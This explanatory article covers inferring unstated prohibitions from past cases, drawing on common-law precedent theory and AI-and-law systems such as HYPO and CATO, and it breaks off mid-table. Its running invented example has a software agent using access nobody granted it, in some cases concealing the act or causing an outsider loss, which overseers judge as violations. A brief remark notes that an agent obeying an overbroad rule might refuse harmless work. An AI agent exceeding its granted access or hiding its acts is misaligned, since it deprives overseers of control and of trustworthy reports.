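# Inferring unstated prohibitions from past cases of wrongdoing

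## What it means to infer a prohibition from past cases

Inferring a prohibition from past cases means using past judgments of particular acts to work out what is forbidden, when no written rule covers those acts. Judges in England and the United States do this routinely. Ethics boards do it less formally, and some researchers now want AI systems to do it too.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A company runs a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and a group of overseers reviews its conduct. The overseers have no written rule, only two past cases. In both, the agent used access that nobody had given it, and the overseers found a violation. In Case A, the agent concealed the act and later undid it completely. In Case B, the affected person had agreed, but an outsider lost money or data. The overseers must now judge a new act, in which the agent again used access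 that nobody had given it, but hid nothing, caused no outsider any loss, and undid the act completely.

The rule "never use access that nobody has given you" fits both old cases and prohibits the new act. The rule "never use such access if you then hide it or if it makes an outsider lose money or data" fits them equally well but permits the new act. The facts and outcomes of A and B give the overseers no reason to prefer either rule.

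### The task

The overseers reason from a case base, a set of past cases with their facts and outcomes. A case is a violation if the decision-makers judged the act wrong, and a cleared case if they examined the act and judged it not wrong. Some records also give the reason for the outcome, which can matter more than any further detail about the facts. If the overseers wrote in Case A that the access was enough to condemn the agent, even though it had repaired everything, the broad rule looks like a much better guess. If they wrote that the concealment decided the outcome, the narrow rule looks much better.

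Inferring a prohibition from past cases may produce a general rule in words, which people can publish, criticise and obey in advance. It may instead produce only a verdict on the new act, which is less useful for planning ahead but easier to reach. For example, if an agent does everything the agent did in Case A and also costs an outsider money, the overseers can call that a violation without having settled the general rule. Sometimes the right answer will be that the past cases leave the matter open.

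A rule inferred from past cases can forbid too much or too little. An agent that obeyed an overbroad rule might refuse harmless work. The easiest way to produce a rule that forbids too little is to stay very close to the facts of a case. For example, a prohibition that included every fact of Case A would forbid the agent to hide an intrusion and then repair it, but would allow it to hide an intrusion and leave the damage. A rule with either mistake can fit the past cases perfectly, because the mistake shows up only in acts that nobody has judged yet. A good fit with past cases is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right.

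### Precedent and its vocabulary

Lawyers have long worked on this problem, and their terms are useful outside the courts. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges' decisions are a source of law. A precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers must follow or distinguish. A case creates a precedent only when the court has to settle a disputed question of law. In most cases, the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

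The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision might have. A decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think the court got the law right, for example because able judges heard full argument and had enough time. It is then evidence about the law, and a reader who finds a flaw in it may discount it. A precedent has practical authority, which means it helps to make the law what it is, so it binds a later court even if that court finds the flaw.

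The same entry illustrates the remaining terms with a dispute over a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. The trustee wrongly transfers the property to a person who pays nothing for it and doesn't know about the wrong. The court orders the recipient to give it back because they received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying. The ruling on those three facts is the *ratio decidendi*, the ground of the decision, which binds later courts. Other remarks in the judgment, such as one about a recipient who had paid half the price, would be *obiter dicta*, things said in passing, which are not binding. Judges seldom label the ratio, so later readers have to extract it, and theorists disagree about how to do so.

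Suppose a second recipient also paid nothing but has since pledged the property as security for a loan. A court that orders the property returned follows the precedent. If the court instead holds that the loan is a relevant difference and lets the recipient keep the property, it distinguishes the precedent, which stays in force for cases like the first. A court that overrules the precedent declares the earlier decision wrong and ends its binding force. Any court may distinguish a precedent, even a junior court dealing with a ruling of the country's highest court, but only some courts may overrule one.

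Rank also determines which decisions are binding. As Neuberger explained in *Willers v Joyce and another* (2016), a judgment of the UK Supreme Court, the English High Court must follow the Court of Appeal, and both must follow the Supreme Court. The trial judge in that case had faced a conflict between an older decision of the House of Lords, the Supreme Court's predecessor, and a newer one of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories. Mostly the same senior judges sit on the Privy Council and the Supreme Court, and Neuberger accepted that the Privy Council's decisions deserve great weight. But it is not a UK court, so its decisions are only persuasive authority, which an English judge should take seriously but need not follow. If a persuasive decision conflicts with a binding one, the judge must follow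 the binding one, even if the persuasive one seems better. Neuberger allowed one exception, when the Privy Council has expressly directed English courts to treat its ruling as English law.

### Why institutions stand by decisions they doubt

People rarely treat their own past choices as binding. Someone who comes to think last year's decision was a mistake decides differently this year, unless somebody has relied on the old choice in the meantime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an individual uses a past decision as a shortcut to the right answer, and a doubt about it is enough to reopen the question. Institutions often regard themselves as bound by a past decision even when they doubt it.

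In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), the US Supreme Court upheld a precedent even though it found no error in the economic analysis offered against it. Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string like Spider-Man. Marvel bought the patent for a lump sum and a 3% royalty with no end date, and later came across *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), which bars royalties for using a patent after it has expired. Kimble asked the Court to overrule *Brulotte* because it rested on bad economics. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that standing by precedent "means sticking to some wrong decisions". The Court requires a "special justification" for overruling a decision, beyond the belief that the earlier judges were mistaken. It added that *Brulotte* had interpreted a statute, so critics could take their complaint to Congress.

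The usual argument for following past decisions is that fairness requires treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if a court treated the first person too harshly, this is no reason to treat the second too harshly as well. The fairness argument does have force where the first decision could properly have gone either way. Legal systems differ, for example, on whether an innocent buyer of stolen goods may keep them, and perhaps neither answer is a mistake. Once a court has chosen one, fairness requires it to treat the next buyer the same way. Appealing to people's expectations instead is circular, because people are entitled to expect a court to repeat itself only if it already has a practice of doing so or some independent reason to.

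Predictability is the better argument. Judges make mistakes and disagree with one another, so if each began afresh, nobody could tell in advance what the law required. When they follow earlier decisions, even some wrong ones, an informed outsider can forecast the next decision and plan around it. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that no two cases are identical, so the maxim about treating like cases alike is nearly empty until someone has chosen which differences to ignore. On his account, judges in a system of precedent must overlook even some relevant differences, because judges with different views can then still produce a stable and coherent body of decisions.

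Schauer notes that most empirical studies of the US Supreme Court find that precedent rarely explains its outcomes, although its opinions cite precedent constantly. The House of Lords held itself strictly bound by its own decisions until the Lord Chancellor, Gardiner (1966), announced on behalf of its judges that they would treat past decisions as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would keep in mind "the especial need for certainty as to the criminal law". That reservation is directly relevant to prohibitions, because a person who guesses the law wrongly may be punished.

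The agent's overseers are like an institution. Their membership changes, they will not always agree, and the people who build and use the agent need to know beforehand what it may do. The overseers therefore have reason to give Cases A and B more weight than a private person gives their own past opinions, while keeping some procedure for correcting a bad decision.

### Factors, and three invented cases

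Before the overseers can compare cases, they have to describe them in the same terms. Researchers who build computer models of legal reasoning do this with factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a study of legal reasoning in language models, defines a factor as a stereotyped pattern of facts that tends to favour one side, plaintiff or defendant. A case is then a set of factors and an outcome. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) stress that a factor records the legal significance of some aspect of a case by naming the party it favours. A list of factors is therefore already partly a judgment about which facts count and which side they favour.

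For prohibitions, the two sides are "violation" and "cleared". An incriminating factor counts towards a violation, and an exculpating factor counts against one. The table lists six invented factors, the two cases already on file, and a third, Case C, in which the overseers cleared the agent. Agreement by the affected person (n1) is different from a grant of access, so v1 and n1 can occur together.

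| Invented example | Counts towards | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1: the agent used access that nobody had given it | violation | yes | yes | yes |
| v2: it concealed the act | violation | yes | no | no |
| v3: an outsider lost money or data | violation | no | yes | no |
| n1: the affected person had agreed | cleared | no | yes | yes |
| n2: the act prevented a worse harm | cleared | no | no | no |
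| n3: the agent fully undid the act | cleared | yes | no | yes |
| **Outcome** | | violation | violation | cleared |
| **Reason the overseers relied on** | | v1 | v1 and v3 | n1 |

In this notation Case A is {v1, v2, n3}, and the new act on the overseers' desk is {v1, n3}.

Case C rules out the broadest rule, that v1 is always enough to forbid an act, because the overseers cleared the agent even though it had used access that nobody had given it. The outcomes still fit more than one rule. "Forbid v1 when v2 or v3 is also present" and "forbid v1 unless n1 and n3 are both present" each give the right result in all three cases, but the first allows the new act and the second forbids it.

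The overseers can infer more from the reasons in the last row than from the outcomes. In Case A they relied on v1 alone, although the agent had fully undone the act, which suggests that undoing an act does not by itself excuse unauthorised access. This supports finding a violation, but whether it requires one depends on how strictly a recorded reason binds later decisions, which formal models of precedent define in different ways. Cases A, B and C cannot show how much weight to give n2, because none of them involved an act that prevented a worse harm.

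### Why anyone wants this for AI systems

Developers mostly tell AI systems how to behave through written documents called constitutions or model specifications. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that any set of laws or safety specifications will sometimes be an incomplete guide to action. The early specifications were short and gave few concrete applications. Newer ones are longer, but the paper finds that their guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" still amounts to a handful of brief scenarios. The common law deals with its own gaps case by case. A real dispute exposes an ambiguity, a court resolves it, and later courts can use the resolution. *Case Repositories* (2023), which proposes a similar approach for aligning AI, calls this method inductive, in contrast to the deductive application of an abstract code.

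Timing also matters. Kolt and colleagues recall what legal scholars call the "pacing problem", in which the law often responds to a new technology too late, after trouble has already appeared. A developer's own rulebook can have the same problem. While people draft, debate and approve a rule, agents keep causing incidents that reviewers have to judge. Until the rule is approved, the judged cases may be the best guidance available on a new kind of act.

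A log of incidents becomes a case base only when somebody examines and judges each act, including the acts that turn out to be harmless. Those judgments become precedents only when later reviewers accept a duty to follow them or explain why a new case differs. Courts inherit that duty, along with the public institutions that, according to Kolt and colleagues, give law much of its legitimacy. A company's overseers would have to adopt the duty themselves and persuade the people affected by the agent that these past judgments deserve such weight.

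## Describing past cases so that they can be compared

The overseers in the agent example were given their six factors. In practice, somebody has to read an account of what happened and decide which facts to record, and everyday resemblance is a poor guide to which ones matter. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon recalls a famous line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car. All of them were dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared the objects themselves would miss this similarity, so it needs a description that already identifies what matters legally.

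### HYPO and its dimensions

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and it set the pattern for this kind of description. The program generates arguments about US trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a business has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A competitor breaks that law if, for example, it gets the information through bribery or deception, or uses information it knows to be confidential. The competitor has a defence if the information was available from legitimate sources or it developed the information independently.

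HYPO describes a case by its dimensions, which are aspects of the case that can vary from strongly favouring the plaintiff to strongly favouring the defendant. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) gives each dimension three parts. The prerequisites are the facts that must be present for the dimension to apply. The "focal slot" is the fact that makes a case stronger or weaker, and the range information records which side a change in that fact favours. For the dimension about disclosed secrets, the focal slot is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's case.

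The worked example is a dispute over power packs for automatic doors, in which the plaintiff, Crown Industries, had revealed its secrets to five outsiders. HYPO first generates an argument for the defendant, citing *Midland-Ross*, which the plaintiff lost after disclosing secrets to outsiders. It then generates a response for Crown based on two differences in scale: the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Data General* had told 6,000 and still won. Its rebuttal for the defendant is that the 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's five had not. HYPO lays out the best arguments on each side and leaves the decision to the user.

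Bench-Capon reports that HYPO grades a plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, but that its bribery dimension has only one point, because a bribe helps the plaintiff and the lack of one doesn't help the defendant. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases, and a typical case used at most four or five of the dimensions. Statistical methods for finding the boundary between wins and losses would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases. The agent's overseers have only three cases, so they depend even more on a good description.

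### CATO and its factors

Ashley later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO replaced dimensions with 26 factors of the kind the overseers use, each either present or absent. To compare two cases, the program only has to check which factors they share and which appear in just one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested six language models on pairs of such cases. All six listed the relevant differences without error, but they did far worse at judging which differences were important.

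The absence of a factor does not usually help the other side. CATO makes an exception for security measures, where it has one factor for a plaintiff who took them (F6) and another for a plaintiff who took none (F19). Bench-Capon (2021) explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that a case may have neither factor, because the plaintiff did something about security but not enough to count in its favour. The usual rule applies to the agent too, so the absence of concealment (v2) is not an excuse. Overseers who think openness should count in the agent's favour have to add an exculpating factor for it.

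Two of CATO's factors show how fine the distinctions can be. F16 applies if a competitor could have worked out the information by reverse engineering, that is, by taking the product apart. F25 applies if the defendant actually did so. Both favour the defendant, F16 because it suggests that the information was not much of a secret, whoever took it and however they got it, and F25 because it suggests that this defendant got it honestly.

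In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe. The court replied that this evidence could not defeat the claim on its own and had to be weighed with the evidence of secrecy. The plaintiff won. Bench-Capon codes the case with F16 for the defendant and F6, among others, for the plaintiff. He codes *Kinnear-Weed v. Humble Oil* with F25 instead of F16, and the defendant won that case even though the plaintiff had taken security measures. The cases differ in other ways, so they don't prove that F25 is the stronger factor, but merging it with F16 would hide that possibility.

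CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy. Factors are reasons for or against more abstract concerns, such as whether the defendant used questionable means. These concerns bear on five legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Bribery and deception are both reasons to conclude that the defendant used questionable means, so a plaintiff whose case involves bribery can rely on a precedent about deception and play down the difference.

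### Restoring degree

A yes-or-no factor does not record degree. CATO's factor for secrets disclosed to outsiders applies whether the plaintiff told five people or 6,000. Likewise, v3 applies whether an outsider lost one duplicate file or an entire customer database, so Case B looks like an equally good precedent for both.

Someone also has to decide how much is enough for the factor to apply. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, object that CATO leaves this to the analyst who codes the case, when the court should decide. HYPO and CATO both started from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Applying it requires judgments of degree, because courts are to consider the "extent" to which outsiders know the information and the "ease or difficulty" of duplicating it.

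Bench-Capon and Atkinson gave nine of CATO's 26 factors a magnitude between 0 and 1, and found that yes or no was enough for the other 17. Where a conclusion requires two conditions, their program uses the lower of the two magnitudes, and where either condition is enough, it uses the higher. Because a court must decide for one side, the program at some point converts the result to a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold chosen in light of the precedents.

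In their invented example, a company keeps drawings of its product in an unlocked drawer, and a visitor left alone in the office photographs them. They score the company's security measures at 0.6, which is good enough if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. This makes it possible to argue separately about how careful the company was and how careful it had to be, which a yes-or-no factor would not allow. Dissenting judges often disagree with the majority on just one of these questions. The numbers are still somewhat artificial, since courts rank situations as better or worse but do not score them, and whoever codes the case has to turn the ranking into a number.

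Describing cases by degree also makes a precedent easier to avoid. The philosopher Horty compared two formal models of precedent. In one, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome. The other also gives force to the reason the court relied on, so it normally constrains later courts more. Horty proved that the two models impose the same constraints when dimensions describe the cases. If a new case is even slightly weaker on one dimension, a court can cite that difference as its reason for deciding the other way. Suppose the outsider in Case B lost 1,000 files. An agent that caused someone to lose 999 could then argue that B did not apply. Horty's remedies include recognising only certain salient values on a dimension, so that a difference of one file no longer counts.

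Recording the magnitude of each listed fact does not help when a relevant fact is missing from the list. According to Bench-Capon's comparison, 12 of CATO's 26 factors match nothing in HYPO, including both of the reverse-engineering factors. A defendant who had honestly taken a product apart would therefore have got no credit for it in HYPO. The gap became apparent when CATO's builders analysed 148 cases instead of 33.

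### Assigning factors by machine

For decades researchers read the cases and coded the factors by hand. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), Santosh, Ashley and colleagues date the first system that combined automatic coding with this kind of legal model to 2009. Coding now takes much less work because of language models. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 suggested factor labels for sentences from court opinions. The experts who checked the suggestions worked faster, with no loss of quality.

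The newest accuracy figure, 98.6%, comes from easy texts. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had language models write and label passages about trade secret disputes. A human auditor checked 220 of them without seeing the labels and agreed with the models on 217. Each passage was two to four sentences long and was meant to express one factor, and the researchers had already thrown out passages in which the labelling models did not confirm that factor. A real opinion is much longer, mixes several factors and reports facts that the parties dispute.

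For real court opinions, the evidence is older and less direct. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the factors labelled in 174 US cases predicted whether the court found that police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, an expert's labels scored 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the prediction method. With the same list of factors, labels from Llama 3 70B came close, at 0.52 and 0.61, while those from GPT-4o scored only 0.32 and 0.41. Both models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better.

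When Gray and colleagues also had language models draw up the list of factors, the best score was 0.36. The models' lists included the police officer's training and experience. Judges mention this constantly in their opinions, but it bears on whether to believe the officer and is not evidence against the driver. A person new to this area of law refined the models' rough list but left this factor in. One model did find a plausible factor missing from the experts' list, the use of disguise, in a case about boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. For now, it is sensible to let a model propose factors and have someone who knows the field remove the bad ones.

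### Where factors are represented inside a model

A model that correctly labels a passage as reverse engineering may have recognised the legally important fact, or only some familiar words. Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to find CATO's factors in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They used three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, with 6,992 passages that expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none.

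For each factor they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to estimate whether the factor is present. They tested the probes on separate passages and measured how reliably each one ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best of three layers, the probes scored at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models.

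They then tried to find the information in a smaller space, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each model's middle layer, a single well-chosen feature gave an average score of about 0.95, and five gave about 0.99. Five features picked at random scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

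The activations contain the information, but these results don't show that the models have the legal concept, because a classifier that used only words and pairs of words also did almost perfectly on the same passages. Zhang and Ashley also didn't suppress or amplify any feature to see whether a model's answers changed, so the models may not use this information when they reason about a case. Larger models and real opinions remain untested.

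In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of both F16 and F25, whereas in the other two models the two had different best predictors. It would be worth checking whether Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three, confuses what a defendant could have done with what the defendant did. The same confusion in an agent's overseer would be serious, because v3 requires an actual loss to an outsider, not just a risk of loss.

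### How the list limits the rule

Even if every case is labelled perfectly, the choice of factors can decide the outcome. Suppose the overseers had left concealment (v2) off their list. Case A, which they recorded as {v1, v2, n3}, would become {v1, n3}, the same as the new act they are judging. Their finding of a violation in A would then look like a direct precedent against the agent, even though only the act in A involved concealment. They also could not state the rule that forbids unauthorised access only when the agent conceals it or an outsider suffers a loss.

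The breadth of each factor also matters. A model proposed some factors to Gray and colleagues that were as vague as "Unusual Behavior" and others that were oddly specific. In the overseers' list, v1 covers both an agent that asked for access and was refused and an agent that never asked. Any prohibition they build from v1 will treat both agents alike, and adding more cases won't distinguish them unless somebody splits the factor.

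The overseers can reduce the problem by keeping the full account of each case next to its factors. When they add a factor, they can then reread the old cases to check for it, because a blank in the record may only mean that nobody looked. But they will tend to add factors they already suspect are important, so whoever draws up the list can make a prohibition broad or narrow before anyone has argued about a case.

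## Finding the rule behind a single decision

To work out what Case A forbids, the overseers need more than its coding as {v1, v2, n3}. The act happened once, but a rule has to cover future acts, so somebody has to restate the facts in general terms. There are always several ways to do that, and they lead to different rules.

### One snail, many rules

The standard example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1932. In Schauer's account (*Thinking Like a Lawyer*, 2009), a companion ordered Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She had drunk about half a glass when the owner topped it up from the opaque bottle and the remains of a snail came out. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer, which replied that it had no contract with her. The Lords assumed that her account was true and ruled that the manufacturer could be liable without a contract.

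Julius Stone, a legal philosopher, used the case to show how many rules one decision can support. Following Stone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the ginger beer was not only a beverage but also a consumable, an article for human use, and something that could injure people if its maker was careless. A rule about beverages covers a mouse in a milk bottle but not glass in a loaf of bread. A rule about articles for human use also covers a shampoo that burns the scalp, and a rule based on the widest description might even cover a badly built wall.

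The other facts raise the same problem. The snail can be described as a snail, a foreign body or a harmful substance, and the defendant as a drinks maker, a manufacturer or a business that handled the goods before they reached the consumer. Combining these with four descriptions of the ginger beer gives 36 possible rules, and Mrs Donoghue wins under every one. The number doubles if the rule may either mention or omit that the bottle was opaque, which mattered because nobody could see what was inside.

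The overseers have the same trouble with Case A. They could say that the agent used access nobody had given it, acted without authority, or abused the trust of the people it worked for. Another agent might have proper access to a company's payment system and make a payment nobody approved. It would be acting without authority but using only the access it had been given. An agent with full power to negotiate for a client might quietly favour the other side, which abuses the client's trust without exceeding the agent's access or formal authority.

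A more abstract description doesn't always give a wider rule. The new act the overseers are judging clearly falls under the description about access, and probably under the one about authority. It less clearly abuses anyone's trust, because it was done openly and fully repaired. Overseers who choose "abused trust" will catch the disloyal negotiator but may permit the new act.

### Wambaugh's reversal test

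In the 1890s Eugene Wambaugh, an American law professor, published a test for students to check whether a case is a precedent for a particular rule. The reader reverses the rule's meaning and asks whether the court could still have reached the same result. If it could, the case is not a precedent for that rule. *Donoghue* passes the test for the rule that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract, because Mrs Donoghue would have lost if the Lords had believed the opposite. It would fail the test for any passing remark the judges made about landlords, because reversing that remark would not have changed the result.

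The test eliminates some candidate rules in Case A. The overseers relied on v1 alone, so they would have found a violation even if they had thought concealment harmless. A rule against concealment therefore fails the test. A rule against using access that nobody gave the agent passes, but so does a rule against acting without authority, because overseers who believed that agents may freely act without authority could not have condemned this agent.

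The result also depends on what counts as reversing a rule. If the reverse of "agents may never act without authority" is "agents may sometimes act without authority", the overseers could accept the reverse and still condemn the agent in Case A. The broad rule then fails, along with almost every rule that goes beyond the exact facts. Under the other way of reversing, rules at several levels of generality pass.

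Lawyers also object that the test mishandles decisions with two independent grounds. Suppose the overseers had written that the unauthorised access and the concealment were each enough on their own for a violation. If a reader reverses either rule, the other still supports the verdict, so under the test Case A would be a precedent for neither. A defender of the test can reverse both rules at once, and then the verdict loses its support. But this shows only that the overseers needed at least one of the two grounds, and later overseers would still have to guess which.

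### Goodhart's material facts

In 1930 Arthur Goodhart proposed a method for finding a case's ratio, or binding rule, that doesn't depend on the court's own statement of the law. In his view, the ratio consists of the outcome and the facts that the judge treated as material. One attraction of this method is that it can be applied to the many precedents that contain little or no reasoning. Where a court gave no opinion, Goodhart would treat every fact on the record as material unless it was irrelevant on its face, which produces a narrow rule.

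If the overseers had recorded no reasons in Case A, his method would give them a rule against the combination of using access nobody granted, concealing the act and then undoing it. That rule would not cover the new act. Because they recorded that they relied on v1, they can drop the concealment from the material facts, which makes the rule wide enough to cover the new act.

Schauer objects that the facts and outcome of a case do not determine how general its rule is. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver whose car had a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The rule might be about Buicks, wheels, cars or consumer products. Goodhart would say the make of the car was not material. But if some other legal rule makes it immaterial, that rule decides the later case and the precedent adds nothing.

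The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar objection by Stone with the dispute over trust property, in which the recipient had paid nothing. She may have lost because she gave nothing at all, in which case she would have won with a token payment. Or she may have lost because she paid less than a reasonable price, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. All these descriptions of her case are true, and a reader cannot choose between them without the court's reasoning.

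Lücke defends a modified version of Goodhart's theory. He takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision, and he wants later courts to compare the actual facts by analogy instead of sorting them into classes and deducing a result. Courts then don't need to choose one correct description of the facts. But the overseers would have no rule to publish, only a case to compare with each new act.

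### The court's own reasons

Schauer's solution is to read what the court said. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a police commissioner had sued a newspaper for libel. The US Supreme Court described him as a public official and the newspaper as "the press", so the case became a precedent for all libel suits by public officials against the press. If the Court had called him a police official, later lawyers would have had to argue whether the ruling should extend to other officials. In the same way, the overseers wrote in Case A that they relied on the unauthorised access. If they had written "acted without authority", the rule would also cover the agent that made the unapproved payment.

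*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* considers four objections to equating the ratio with the judge's stated rule. The judge may state no rule, or one that is too wide or too narrow, and in an appeal court several judges may state unrelated rules. Even a careful opinion can leave more than one possible rule. In *Donoghue*, Lord Atkin, one of the majority, stated a rule about manufacturers whose products reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. He also stated a much wider principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they can foresee harming.

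British appeal judges have traditionally each given their own opinion, and Schauer explains that lawyers then look for a reason that a majority share. Suppose two of three overseers find a violation. If one relies on the access and the concealment, and the other on the access and the harm to an outsider, the ratio is the access, the reason they share. If one relies only on the access and the other only on the concealment, the case has an outcome but no ratio.

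Later courts may restate even a clearly stated rule, because its exact wording does not bind them. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), a case about an injury from a machine that removes onion tops, a New York court read *MacPherson* as covering only defects that the user could not reasonably have noticed. Anyone who wanted to know what *MacPherson* stood for then had to read *Campo* as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this makes precedents vaguer than most statutes but doesn't prove that they contain no rules. Lawyers have to interpret statutes too, though the conventions for doing so are more settled.

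Schauer points out that a reason is always more general than the result it supports, so a court that gives one says more than it needs to decide the case. The surplus is *obiter dictum* by the traditional definition, but nobody could apply the case to new facts without it. He concludes that lawyers should not make too much of the line between holding and dictum. An advocate who asks a lower court to disregard a higher court's words as mere dicta usually fails.

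Reading the stated reasons helps the overseers more than any of the other methods, provided that they write their reasons down. They can adopt a rule today that every decision must record its ground, in words as general as they intend the ground to be, whereas courts cannot go back and add reasons to old judgments that lack them.

### What a precedent contributes

These methods reflect a deeper disagreement about what a precedent adds to the law. Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Schauer are among those who think it lays down a rule. On this view, Case A works like a small statute that forbids agents to use access nobody has given them, and later overseers must apply it to every act it covers. This view explains why lawyers separate the ratio from other remarks. It is harder to reconcile with the loose wording of most judgments, and with the freedom of even lower courts to distinguish a case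 that falls within the rule.

Others look beneath the rule to the principle that justifies it. Stephen Perry and Michael Moore have defended versions of this view, which explains why judgments contain long explanations and why judges care little about exact wording. In Case A, the principle might be that people are entitled to decide who enters their systems. On that principle, the new act is also wrong, because undoing it doesn't restore that choice. If the principle is only that agents must not leave damage behind, it is hard to see why the overseers found a violation in Case A.

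Moore looks beyond any single case for the principles that best fit and justify past results taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describe Ronald Dworkin's view, which readers often equate with Moore's, as more complex because he distinguished a precedent's "enactment" force from its "gravitational" force. Roughly, a precedent has enactment force through its wording, as a statute does, and gravitational force through its rationale, which can influence cases that the wording does not cover.

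The main objection to the principle account is that it gives the ratio too small a role. Courts must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. Outside the ratio, they may borrow the precedent's reasoning by analogy, but they don't have to. If the underlying principle were binding, those analogies would be binding too. A principle can also fail to settle how general the rule is. People's right to decide who enters their systems supports a rule about access, data or devices equally well, so the choice may still depend on the overseers' actual words.

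Grant Lamond treats a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in one case. The ratio states the facts that the court thought decisive and implies that nothing else in the case outweighed them. Later courts need not apply this as a rule, but they must treat the case as correctly decided, so they can distinguish it only by pointing to a fact that it lacked. The agent in Case A had undone its act, so the overseers cannot clear another agent just for undoing its act without implying that Case A was wrongly decided.

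This account has trouble with precedents that a later court believes are wrong. If the reasons never supported the result, any small difference might seem enough to justify not following it. Lamond answers that a difference counts only if it makes a better case against the earlier result than the original facts did. Suppose a court thinks the ruling on trust property was wrong and now faces a case about land instead of money. It must still follow the ruling unless land raises some special consideration. Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons. But the overseers already think in terms of considerations for and against, so Lamond's account fits their practice better than a fixed rule does, and it is less demanding than having to agree on a principle.

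### Branting's model

In 1993 Karl Branting proposed a computational model in which the ratio is the whole justification of a decision, laid out as a chain of steps from the facts to the verdict. Some steps connect one abstract idea to another, and others connect an abstract idea to particular facts. The model therefore represents several levels of generality and the links between them.

Branting used *Bourhill v Young*, a British negligence case from 1943, to show why the chain matters. The legal scholar Rupert Cross had observed that a court could reject the claim either because the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty of care or because his conduct was not the proximate cause of her harm, meaning that the link between them was too remote. The facts and the result are the same on both theories, but the outcome of a later case might depend on which one the court had adopted. Branting's model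 gives each theory its own chain. He argued that programs that compare cases only by their facts and outcomes cannot represent the difference, and he applied this criticism to HYPO's dimensions.

Case A can also be drawn as two chains, both ending in a violation. In the first, the agent used access that nobody had given it, so it acted without authority. In the second, it used that access and concealed the fact, so it abused trust. The new act fits every step of the first chain, but it doesn't fit the second because it wasn't concealed. The agent that made the unapproved payment doesn't match the first chain's step about access, but the overseers could still apply the later step, that acting without authority is a violation.

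The model depends on somebody supplying the chain. It can store the overseers' theory and apply it consistently, but if they never explained Case A, both drawings fit the decision and the model cannot determine which one is right.

### Facts and arguments as predictors

*What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) used data to try to settle part of this debate. It compared Goodhart's view that the facts of a precedent matter most with a view it attributes to Lord Halsbury, that the judge's arguments matter most. The data came from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which print the facts and the legal reasoning under separate headings. The court has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, but there is good evidence that it treats its past decisions as precedents.

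Their collection contained 9,585 judgments that cited at least one other available judgment. They trained a neural network to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, or of its protocols, the court would find violated. One version received only the facts of the new case. Another also received the facts and outcomes of the cases it cited, and a third received their arguments and outcomes instead. The researchers then measured how much uncertainty remained in each version's predictions on 982 test cases, in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

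The new case's facts left 2.99 nats of uncertainty. Adding the precedents' facts reduced this by 0.18 nats (6%) to 2.81, while adding their arguments instead reduced it by 0.31 nats (10%) to 2.68. Both reductions were statistically significant, as was the difference between them. The abstract gives 0.38 nats for the arguments, which does not match the paper's results.

The pattern varied from right to right. The table gives the share of uncertainty about some articles that each kind of information removed.

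| Article of the Convention | Precedents' facts | Precedents' arguments |
|---|---|---|
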